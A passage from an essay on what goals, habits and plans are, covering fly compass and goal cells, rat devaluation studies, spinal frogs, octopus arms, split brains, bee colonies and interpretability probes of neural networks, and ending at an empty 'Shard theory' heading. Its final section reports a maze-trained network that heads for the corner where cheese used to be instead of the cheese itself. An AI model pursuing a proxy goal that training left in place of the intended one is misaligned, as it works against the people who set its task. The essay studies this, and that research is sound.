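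One group of neurons in a fly's brain acts as a compass. A patch of activity moves across it as the fly turns, and the patch's position corresponds to the fly's heading. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a similar patch in another group, the FC2 cells. They took a bar that the fly controlled by turning, moved it by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, as if something had spun the fly round. The compass patch moved by about 90 degrees, but on average the FC2 patch stayed where it was. When the fly regained control of the bar, it turned back to its old heading.

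This is only moderately good evidence that FC2 cells carry the goal, because the researchers analysed the trials in which the fly did turn back. Their next experiment provides much stronger evidence. They used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two places, about half the width of the group apart. The flies tended to hold one heading when the laser was on the first place and another when it was on the second. The two headings differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 expected from the distance between the places. Flies whose FC2 cells didn't respond to the laser didn't switch headings this way. Activating one place also reduced activity elsewhere in the group, most of all in the cells furthest away. This suppression, which the heater and cooler in one room lacked, probably stops a fly from having two goal directions at once.

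Other cells compare the goal with the heading. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) liken this circuit to a servomechanism, a device that keeps a machine pointed at a target. In their model, three groups of cells each receive a copy of the heading rotated by a fixed angle. The closer a group's copy is to the goal, the more active the group becomes. The group whose copy is rotated 67.5 degrees to the right drives right turns, and the group whose copy is rotated 67.5 degrees to the left drives left turns. The third group, whose copy is rotated 180 degrees, makes the fly turn faster in whichever direction it is turning.

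| Where the fly is facing | Right-turn copy's distance from goal | Left-turn copy's distance from goal | Speed-up copy's distance from goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 67.5° | 67.5° | 180° | Walks straight |
| 30° to the left of it | 37.5° | 97.5° | 150° | Turns right |
| Directly away from it | 112.5° | 112.5° | 0° | Turns fast, either way |

Without the speed-up cells, a fly facing directly away from its goal might get stuck, because the left and right signals would cancel out. But flies turn quickly when the bar jumps and leaves them facing the wrong way, and the speed-up cells are most active then. When Westeinde and colleagues activated these cells artificially, flies usually turned, but often in an unpredictable direction.

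This is nearly the arrangement Powers described, with a reference signal, a perception and a comparison, all of which researchers can record. It also supports the suspicion that the dung beetle's goal isn't anything in the sky.

The stored direction also fits the definition of a representation, because it can be wrong. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, had flies walk in the dark through an imaginary vinegar-scented corridor 50 millimetres wide. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly stepping out of the smell and coming back. Biologists had mostly thought that insects follow a smell by reflex, heading upwind when they detect it and casting from side to side when they lose it. Some flies strayed hundreds of millimetres into clean air, where they could use the wind to tell which way they were facing but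 not where the smell was. They still returned by more direct routes than simulated flies that took the same kinds of steps and turns at random. The FC2 cells began to signal the direction of the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way, and flies tracked the edge much less well when the researchers silenced these cells.

In one experiment, the corridor disappeared while the flies were outside it. They headed for where the edge should have been and kept going for hundreds of millimetres. As with Perry's missing pin, a stored direction could be guiding the search, since the smell was no longer there to do so. A few encounters with the smell at a new angle were enough to replace the stored direction, which faded when the smell came and went regardless of how the fly moved. However, the flies seemed to remember only the edge's direction, not its distance, so the representation may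 include nothing more than a direction.

A fruit fly can keep the same goal direction for days. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, kept flies on the ball day and night and fed them drops of sugar water. Of the 81 flies in the main experiment, 26 lived for at least a week. Many of these kept to roughly one direction, and one ended up 264 metres, or 88,000 body lengths, from its starting point. In further tests, the researchers rotated the scene by 90 degrees every hour, and flies repeatedly corrected their course. After twelve hours of darkness, in which they could only walk in circles, flies went back to their old direction.

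The flies kept their direction overnight, just as the woman's intention to take the 8.15 train survives a night's sleep, so they have one of the features that Bratman attributes to intentions. But they did not always keep to it. Some went another way for half a day or longer, and one changed direction on the fifth day. There is no sign that the direction gave a fly problems to solve or options to rule out. It is also unclear what the walking was for, because flies that got sugar on a timer, whether or not they walked, behaved in much the same way. The flies may have been looking for company or protein, since they had neither. If they weren't, their goal served no obvious interest.

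The goal circuit shares control of the fly's legs with other pathways. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, a steering neuron called DNa02 combines signals from the stored goal with more direct signals from the senses of smell and temperature. So a fly has both a loop with a stored reference and some of Brooks's direct links from sensing to acting.

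### The digger wasp's reputation

Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* have long been the standard example of animals that only seem to know what they are doing. A female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a little way off while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance, left it there and inspected the burrow again. He did this forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour.

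The philosopher Fred Keijzer looked up the original observations for *The Sphex story* (2013) and found that they were mixed. Fabre reported that wasps from another colony dragged the cricket directly inside after two or three moves. Later experimenters, the last of them in 1985, also found that some wasps repeated the inspection many times and others did not. Popular accounts included the forty repetitions but left out these other results.

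Even a wasp that inspects her burrow forty times may not be following a blind routine, because something could have blocked the tunnel or crawled into it since she last looked, and losing the cricket would set her back more than checking again. A more serious problem is that Fabre moved the cricket but didn't change whether the wasp had any use for it. A wasp that represents a stocked burrow could pass or fail his test, and so could one that merely goes through the steps. To find out whether an animal acts for the sake of a result, an experimenter has to change how much the animal wants that result.

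### What a rat expects from a lever

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

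This design is called outcome devaluation. No food came during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now produced something nasty. The rats with an aversion to the free food had been through the same treatment, and a later test showed that their aversion was about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. A rat that had merely learned to press whenever it saw the lever should have kept pressing, because nothing bad had ever happened to it at the lever. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad.

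Experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in the 1990s make it unlikely that the cage reminded the rats of the nasty food and put them off doing anything there. Rescorla's rats earned one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. After he paired one of the foods with illness, they did less of the action that had produced it, even though the lever and the chain were in the same cage.

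A rat's representations can also be out of date. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Straight after their only session with sugar, eight of the rats had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The others had it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. Before the injections, the two groups had worked at nearly the same rate, about six actions of each kind per minute. In the next day's test without sugar, the rats that had fallen ill straight away did less of the second action but just as much of the first.

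In a second experiment, all of the rats had the injection straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats did less of the first action too. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to taste the sugar again to find out that it has become disgusting, and until then keeps taking the first step toward it. They attribute the drop in the second action to a more direct process, which affects whatever the animal does just before the food arrives. If they are right, a sequence of only two actions involves two kinds of control, and only one depends on what the rat has learned about the value of the result.

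This is good evidence that the rat represents the food and acts partly because of what it represents. A control theorist can accept this and say that a higher loop has stopped setting a reference for that food. But the rat must also have stored which action leads to which food, as Toto stored which corridor led to the storeroom, and merely comparing a perception with a reference doesn't provide that. The test doesn't show that rats compare long sequences of actions or commit to one.

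### When practice turns an action into a habit

With enough practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food that it would now refuse to eat, and psychologists then call the pressing a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough.

Habits depend on more than repetition. Bouton and his colleagues rewarded rats for pressing only during a 30-second tone. When only half of the tones brought food, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, but they formed a habit when every tone brought food. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once its result is predictable. The rate of reward may also matter. In one experiment from *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats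 stayed sensitive when food was available every 90 seconds on average, but not when it was available every 15 seconds. However, the 15-second schedule also gave them more food in total.

Brain damage can separate the two kinds of control. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, destroyed one of two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain, and then tested whether devaluing the reward still made a difference:

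| Rats | After a little training | After a lot of training |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic region damaged | No | No |
| Infralimbic region damaged | Yes | Yes |

The rats in the last row had practised as much as the others, but they still responded to the change in value. So rats keep their knowledge of the food, but practice lets a second process take over, and that process needs the infralimbic region. Bouton's results agree with this, since an unexpected reward or a move to a different cage can make a habit goal-directed again. Killeen and colleagues predict much the same thing, because in their hierarchy a surprise moves a habit back up to a higher level.

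Two rats may press a lever at the same rate in identical cages, one to get food and the other out of habit, so ordinary observation can miss the difference. Dennett can accept this difference because the rats would behave differently if the food were devalued. The case is more awkward for enactivists, who say that a habit sets its own standard. A rat that works for food it would refuse is maintaining the habit, but it is hard to see how the rat benefits.

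Failing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal has a habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions, responded to it after sixteen, and ignored it again after thirty-one. The beginners treated an unfamiliar lever much like the one they had trained on, while the experienced rats reliably told the two apart, so the beginners may not have learned yet what their lever did.

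### The trouble with finding habits in people

Producing habits in people by the same method has been much harder. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues knew of only one published success when they wrote *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). In that study, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009), 31 people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had practised for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted than those who had practised for one.

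De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get such an effect, twice with Tricomi's own task, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students. Those with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Thirty-three trials is little practice compared with what rats get, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people for three days and used a different test, in which responding prevented the reward instead of producing it. They found no sign of habits in three experiments.

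People may have habits that laboratory tests fail to detect. A man who has driven the same way to work for years may set off in that direction on a Saturday, but a laboratory volunteer has just heard that something has changed and has little to do except think about it. The tests may also be at fault. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit, because someone who still slightly wants a snack has a reason to press for it. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, hurried people through two tests, one based on devaluation and the other on changing which response was correct, and got different results. So the division between habits and goal-directed actions rests mainly on work with rodents.

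### Experiments that would separate the views

Brooks's account fits the bacterium best, and Powers's fits the fly. Neither fully explains the moderately trained rat, which represents both the result and how to get it, but nobody has shown that the rat has intentions in Bratman's sense.

An experimenter could test the fly with outcome devaluation. The fly would first learn to return to the edge of the vinegar corridor, then smell vinegar somewhere else together with something unpleasant, such as heat. If its FC2 cells still pointed toward the edge once it was back in clean air, the direction would probably be its whole goal, as in a single control loop. If the cells stopped pointing there before the fly smelled any vinegar again, the direction would seem to be a means to something else that the fly represents.

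Rodent studies lack the kind of evidence that the FC2 laser experiment provided in flies. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that devaluation works in mice whose heads are held still, which makes it easier to record from their brains during the test. After 45 minutes of drinking the flavour they had worked for, mice with limited training pressed less than they did after drinking another flavour. If researchers could find the activity that represents each flavour and replace one pattern with the other, the mouse should change levers. That would show that the representation directs the action, as the FC2 experiment did for a fly's heading.

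Testing for an intention would be harder. A rat could choose in the morning between two feeding places that open at noon. Late in the morning, it could come across an unfamiliar food, and eating it would sometimes make the rat miss the noon meal. If the rat turned the food down only in those cases, it would be doing something like the woman who refuses a concert ticket because of a wedding. Sticking to its choice wouldn't be enough to show an intention, since a thermostat with two thresholds also does that.

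No experiment of this sort would settle the whole disagreement. Suppose researchers silenced a fly's FC2 cells and had a computer store the goal direction, compare it with the fly's compass and drive the steering neurons. If the fly walked exactly as before, Dennett would have no reason to say it had lost its goal. Someone who identifies the goal with the reference signal would have to say the goal was now in the computer.

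## When many loops make one agent

A fruit fly keeps to one goal direction at a time because the cells encoding that direction suppress the cells for other directions. But the fly also has loops for smell, temperature, balance and hunger, and all of them use the same six legs. Someone who thinks that goals consist of feedback loops still has to explain why the goals belong to one fly rather than to the separate loops inside it.

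### What might hold an agent together

Parasites are a problem for the simplest answer, which is that loops make up one agent when they are in one body. When the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The climbing serves the fluke, which has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, while the ant's foraging still serves the ant.

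A person has what Okasha calls unity of purpose if her goals fit together reasonably well and her actions tend to further them. If she lacks it badly enough, we can no longer say what she is trying to do. An organism has something similar if its traits all evolved because they contribute to its own survival and reproduction. Some males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* don't fully meet this condition, because genes on their X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y. This leaves the fly with far fewer sperm but helps the X chromosome to spread. Okasha thinks that organisms suppress most such conflicts, which is why we can usually treat them as agents. According to *How many ways can you die?*, he accepts that unity of purpose sometimes partly breaks down.

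Okasha also argues that functions belong to parts and goals to wholes. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but the goal of warning its companions belongs to the meerkat. Unity of purpose allows a biologist to move from statements about the functions of parts to statements about the goals of the whole. However, parts can serve the same purpose without working together, just as two lifeboats racing to the same wreck may collide.

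Perhaps the parts also have to share information. But thermostats in adjoining rooms share a little information through the wall, so this criterion has to specify how much is enough. Or perhaps the parts need a way to settle conflicts, which the heater and cooler working against each other in one room don't have. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goals in biology, combines several of these ideas. It counts a collection of parts as an agent to the extent that the parts are integrated well enough to achieve goals that differ from their own in scale or kind.

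### Settling conflicts without a planner

Biologists and roboticists use the term "action selection" for the problem of what to do next when several behaviours need the same muscles. One solution is for the behaviours to inhibit each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smell of food gives a deer an urge to feed with a strength of 8, and the smell of a wolf gives it an urge to flee with a strength of 10. Each behaviour's activity is the strength of its urge minus *w* times the activity of the other behaviour, and can't fall below zero:

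feeding = 8 − w × fleeing

fleeing = 10 − w × feeding

| Strength of inhibition (*w*) | Which behaviour started first | Feeding settles at | Fleeing settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Either | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | Feeding | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | Fleeing | 0 | 10 |

When inhibition is weak, both behaviours stay active, and the deer may stretch toward the food while edging away. Strong inhibition lets one behaviour shut the other down completely, so a deer that was already eating would carry on until the urge to flee rose above 16. This prevents the dithering seen in the robot that keeps switching between two doors, but it is dangerous when wolves are near because the deer flees too late. Natural selection could fix that by making fleeing inhibit feeding more strongly than feeding inhibits fleeing.

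Ten behaviours that all inhibit each other need 90 one-way links, and an eleventh adds 20 more. If each behaviour instead sends a signal to a central switch and receives one back, ten behaviours need only 20 links, and an eleventh adds two. In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney used this argument to propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are such a switch.

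Output cells in the basal ganglia fire constantly and hold back the brain's centres for movement. The rest of the brain sends signals for different behaviours to a part of the basal ganglia called the striatum. A strong signal makes striatal cells silence the output cells that hold back one behaviour. This first pathway releases the behaviour, while a second pathway holds the others back more strongly. In 2010, Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues tested the two pathways in mice by switching on striatal cells with light. The mice moved more when the researchers activated the first pathway and less when they activated the second. Later recordings showed that both pathways become active when a mouse starts to move, so the circuit is more complicated than a simple switch.

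A switch of this kind compares the strength of the requests and doesn't need to predict the results of granting them, so a system can settle its conflicts without a planner. The system could still contain a planner, because a plan can be the source of a request. When a man turns down breakfast for the sake of a good lunch, his plan may have produced a stronger request than his hunger did.

### The frog without a brain

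In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs that started a decades-long dispute. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the most famous experiment as later textbooks presented it. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves its spinal cord intact, hangs the frog from a hook, and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter washes the thigh, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot, and applies the acid again. The frog now typically uses its other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

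Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord has a consciousness of its own. The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while it still had a brain, and that they only seemed purposeful because they were complicated. But if an experimenter lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises its other leg to the same position and wipes, a movement hardly any frog can have practised. Lotze could say that the frog had learned something more general, such as how to bring one foot to the other leg wherever it is. But an ability that works in positions new to the frog is close to what Pflüger meant by purpose, apart from the consciousness.

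Klein argues that no experiment could have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether purposeful behaviour is a sign of consciousness. The question of goals is easier to settle because Nagel's tests don't involve consciousness. A frog that switches feet has reached the same end by different means.

In *Science* in 1980, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman reported on spinal frogs, whose spinal cords had been disconnected from the brain. When they irritated the skin of a foreleg, the frog wiped it with a hind leg, and the angle of the hip depended on where the foreleg was. The same patch of skin can be in many places, so a frog that always made the same movement would often miss it. Circuits in the cord must therefore combine information about which patch is irritated and where the foreleg is.

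Sergio and Ostry (1993), in *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, found a limit to this ability. They placed tiny pieces of acid-soaked blotting paper at eight positions on the backs of spinal bullfrogs and tracked the hind leg. The further forward the paper was, the further forward the frog placed its foot. The frog did not adjust for the paper's distance from the midline, but it still removed the paper, because a piece further out met a different part of the foot. The frog aimed in only one direction, though to someone watching it would have seemed to aim at the paper itself.

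One of Pflüger's allies, the English writer and physiologist G. H. Lewes, did an experiment that bears more directly on unity. He cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back and left the brain intact. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled away on its front legs, dragging its hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes concluded that each segment had its own centre of will.

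Whether or not the frog's hind half had a will, Lewes's experiment counts against two of the criteria. The halves were still in one body, and their circuits had evolved to serve the same end, yet neither half helped the other to escape. They had lost the nerve connections that would have carried information between them. *Anatomy and Physiology*, a nineteenth-century digest of foreign journals, reports that even cutting a frog into several pieces leaves reflexes in every piece that contains some spinal cord.

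Removing only the cerebral hemispheres has a different effect. The biologist T. H. Huxley wrote in 1870 that a frog without them can see, swallow, jump and swim, but does none of these things spontaneously and will starve unless someone puts food in its throat. If something irritates its hind legs, it hops toward the light of a window and goes around any barrier in the way. The hemispheres include the frog's striatum, so the operation removes much of the switch described above, which may partly explain why the frog starts nothing by itself. It can still coordinate its whole body toward an end once something outside it prompts it to act.

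### One octopus and eight arms

Even an intact octopus raises the question of whether it is one agent. It has about 500 million neurons, and Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025) report in *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* that some 330 million of them are outside the brain. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between the arms and the brain, then stimulated the arms by touch or with electricity. The arms extended almost exactly as they do in an intact octopus. So the brain doesn't have to work out how each part of an arm should bend, and may only need to start the movement and set its direction.

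This is good evidence that the arm contains the routine for extending, but not that it has a goal, since it extended whether or not there was anything to reach. Some octopuses shed an arm to distract a predator, and the arm keeps moving for a long time, which helps the octopus escape but does not benefit the arm.

The zoologist Martin Wells argued in the 1970s that an octopus would need exceptional computing power to keep track of a single arm, and that there was no evidence it had such power. Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, using a maze with three compartments, one of them visually marked. The octopus had to reach the marked compartment with one arm, and it succeeded, which means that something combined what its eyes saw with information about where its arm was.

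In that experiment the octopus might have guided its arm just by watching it, so Gutnick's group built Y-shaped mazes that the animal couldn't see into. *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, a press release from OIST, the Japanese institute where she worked, describes the tests. Six octopuses had to learn whether food was down the left or the right tube, and five succeeded. Another six had to learn whether a rough or a smooth tube led to food, even though the tubes sometimes swapped sides, and again five succeeded. The octopuses shot an arm straight down one tube in the first maze, but in the second they felt their way slowly and sometimes turned back to try the other side.

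Once the octopuses had learned the maze, they could solve it with arms that had never been in it. If each arm had learned the task for itself, a new arm would have had to start from the beginning. So the brain stored which way led to food, while the arm did the sensing and much of the steering.

The arms also cooperate with each other. Gendreau and colleagues let fourteen octopuses search inside an opaque, rock-like dome. After one arm had touched something, the next arm to join in was one of its two neighbours 44 per cent of the time, compared with the 29 per cent expected if the octopuses had chosen at random among the other seven arms. They usually had three to five arms in the dome at once and held on to the outside with the rest. This needn't involve a central decision about each arm. More distant arms mostly joined in when they happened to be near an opening, and the researchers think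 the arms' own nerves may control the sweeping search.

An arm is itself made of smaller units. Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, found that the arm's nerve cord consists of repeated segments, and that several neighbouring segments must work together to supply the arm's muscles. Olson and Ragsdale (2026), in *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, traced bundles of fibres that run along the cord, some serving the suckers and others the arm muscles. Even the thick bundle between arm and brain seems to carry connections that begin and end within the arm. These fibres could let an arm coordinate gripping and bending without the brain, although anatomy alone can't show what signals they carry.

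### Two hemispheres

The two halves of the human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a band of roughly 200 million nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested patients after this operation by flashing words and pictures to one side of the point they were looking at. The right hemisphere receives what appears on the left and controls most movements of the left hand, but speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. When the word "key" appeared on the left, a patient typically said he had seen nothing, while his left hand picked out a key by touch.

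Sometimes the hands came into conflict. One patient, W.J., would pull his trousers up with one hand and down with the other. In a test where he had to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern, his left hand did well and his right hand did badly. When he was supposed to use only the right, the left kept trying to take over. His hands were working toward opposite results with the trousers, but with the blocks they were working toward the same result and got in each other's way, like the two lifeboats.

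Reports like these led Sperry to think that the operation had left two minds in one head. But most are anecdotes, and open conflict between the hands is rare and usually fades within weeks of surgery. Elizabeth Franz and colleagues found in 1996 that the division can even help split-brain patients draw a different shape with each hand at the same time, which other people find very hard, although the patients' hands still moved in time with each other.

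In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the idea of two minds. They tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. Shapes appeared on the left or the right, and the patients reported what they had seen and where, using the left hand, the right hand or speech. They did well above chance on both sides, and how they answered made no difference, even when they felt confident. On the classic account, they should have been unable to report anything on the left with the right hand or speech. However, they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had split the patients' perception but had not created two conscious perceivers.

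Gazzaniga, Lukas Volz and others replied that two separated hemispheres could produce the same results. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and the hemispheres may also send each other cues through the body. In an example Gazzaniga described in 1967, a patient had to name a red or green light that only his right hemisphere could see. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had to guess. When he heard himself guess wrong, he frowned, shook his head and corrected himself. Apparently the right hemisphere produced the frown, and the left used it as a cue to change the answer.

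A frown can distinguish two colours, but it would be a slow way to convey a position on a screen. However, pathways lower in the brain, which the operation leaves in place, may carry rough information about where something is. In a joint review in 2020, Pinto, Volz and other researchers agreed that perception stays largely split after the operation, while control of action seems unified under some conditions. They did not settle how many minds there are. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter has argued that each hemisphere supports its own thinker, but that together the two are one person.

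The question of goals depends on how much of a signal gets through, how fast, and whether it affects what the other side does. It may not matter much whether the signal travels through nerve fibres or by way of a frown. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), by Tyler Santander and colleagues, gives surprising evidence about how much needs to get through. They scanned the brains of adults who had had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres. In patients with a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres had largely stopped rising and falling together. But in a patient who still had about a centimetre at the very back of the corpus callosum, the hemispheres were coordinated much as they are in other people, and behavioural tests showed no signs of a split.

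This evidence comes from very few people, and brain activity that rises and falls together isn't the same as shared goals. But it suggests that unity doesn't decline in proportion to the connections lost. A small remaining part of the connection may be enough to preserve nearly all of the unity until that part is lost too.

### Whose goal it is

In all three cases, how united the parts are depends on the task. Split-brain patients walk, sleep and cook as one person but can't compare two shapes presented on opposite sides. The spinal frog coordinates its legs well enough to remove acid, but it would starve with food beside it. The question of whether such a creature is one agent or several seems to have no useful answer unless we say what it is doing.

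A more useful question for any particular goal is what the other parts do when one part fails. When Pflüger's frog lost a foot, its other foot took over. When an octopus put a new arm into the maze, that arm went the way the brain had learned through other arms. By contrast, if someone unplugs the cooler that shares a room with a heater, the heater doesn't start cooling, so the temperature the two had produced was never their joint goal. Likewise, the boy who stands two metres from a dog doesn't have that distance as a goal, since nothing else in him would keep it if he lost his fear.

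By this test, two kidneys share a goal, because when someone donates one, the other grows and filters more blood. This result is awkward, but it is probably best to accept it. The test shows whether parts work together toward a particular end, and a pair of kidneys does so for only one. An animal's parts take over from each other for a great many ends, and when those ends conflict, something like the basal ganglia selects between them. That is a reason to call the animal, but not the pair of kidneys, an agent.

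The test also helps decide whether an agent can have a goal that none of its parts has. Neither of the frog's hind legs has the goal of removing acid, since each does only part of the work and either can be spared. But the goal may belong to circuits in the spinal cord, which is also part of the frog. A honeybee colony is a clearer case because it has nothing like a spinal cord. In the 1990s Zhi-Yong Huang and Gene Robinson removed the foragers from colonies, and younger bees began foraging earlier than usual. When the researchers kept the foragers in the hive, the younger bees started later. Contact with older bees seems to slow a young bee's development into a forager, so when there are fewer foragers, more young bees start foraging.

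The colony replaces lost foragers, as the frog replaced its foot, although no bee counts them or compares their number with a standard. In the simulated ring around a guru, by contrast, a person would fill a gap only to keep his own distances. A control theorist can even find a reference value in the colony, which is the number of foragers at which as many bees start foraging as stop. If that counts as a goal, it belongs to the colony and not to any bee, and the same could be true of a group of people or AI agents. Someone who thinks a goal requires a representation will deny that it is one, because nothing in the hive represents the right number of foragers.

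## Whether trained neural networks contain goals and plans

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using stored weights and passes on the results. These numbers are the network's activity. A researcher can read all of them, change any of them, and run the network again from exactly the same starting point. Researchers who study bees or nerve cells can record from only a few at a time, and they can't return a hive to an earlier state to see what would have happened if one thing had been different.

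Networks are also a good test because nobody designs their behaviour in detail. Connell wrote Herbert's rules, and Matarić gave Toto a way to make maps, but reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights so that actions that led to a reward become more likely. In the "model-free" kind, engineers supply neither a model of how the world responds to actions nor a procedure for searching possible moves. Any plan researchers find in such a network therefore came from training, presumably because it helped, and finding only separate reactions would mean the task didn't need a plan.

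### Reading activity and changing it

Take a network that plays a board game by pushing boxes, and suppose that one of its layers has 32 numbers for each square. A researcher wants to know whether those numbers contain information about where the next box on that square will go. She records them during thousands of games and notes what later happened on each square: a push up, down, left or right, or no push at all. She then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the answer from the activity. For each possible answer *k*, the probe learns a list of 32 weights, *w*ₖ, and multiplies them by the 32 numbers, *g*:

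scoreₖ = wₖ · g

The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. With five answers, the whole probe has only 160 weights.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't represent what the probe predicts. A large probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers often train a second probe on the raw board and check that it does worse. The network may also contain the information without using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan them. A representation has to affect what the system does because of what it stands for, so a successful probe provides only half of the evidence for one.

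The other half comes from intervention. A researcher can add the weights *w*ₖ to the activity, which pushes it toward the pattern that goes with answer *k*, and see whether the network's behavior changes to match that answer. She can also copy activity from one run into another, which is called activation patching. Both methods resemble the experiment in which a laser changed a fly's goal direction.

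Probes and interventions can give different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions did. This result alone would suggest that all three models had stored a plan. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never changed the rhyme, but replacing the activity at the last word of the first line often did. Those two models apparently get the rhyme from that word when they produce the rhyming word, much as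 Brooks's robots looked at the world again.

### Cheese or corner

An early study of this kind, from 2023, concerned a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In later mazes the cheese could be anywhere, and the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

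In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. So the network's choice depended partly on the layout of the maze.

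Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each of which works as a rough map of the maze. In eleven of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these eleven channels with those the same channels had for another maze. The network's most likely move where the paths split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

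Raising a single number out of 32,768 often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze. This worked better for places near the usual path to the corner than for places far from it. Changing all eleven channels worked a little better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

It is less clear that these channels hold a goal. They track where the cheese is, so overwriting them may just make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. Moving the lamp redirects Braitenberg's cart in the same way, and the cart has no stored goal. In the fly, different cells carried the goal and the perception. In the maze network, the attraction to cheese presumably comes from how later layers use the channels, which these experiments did not trace.

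### Shard theory

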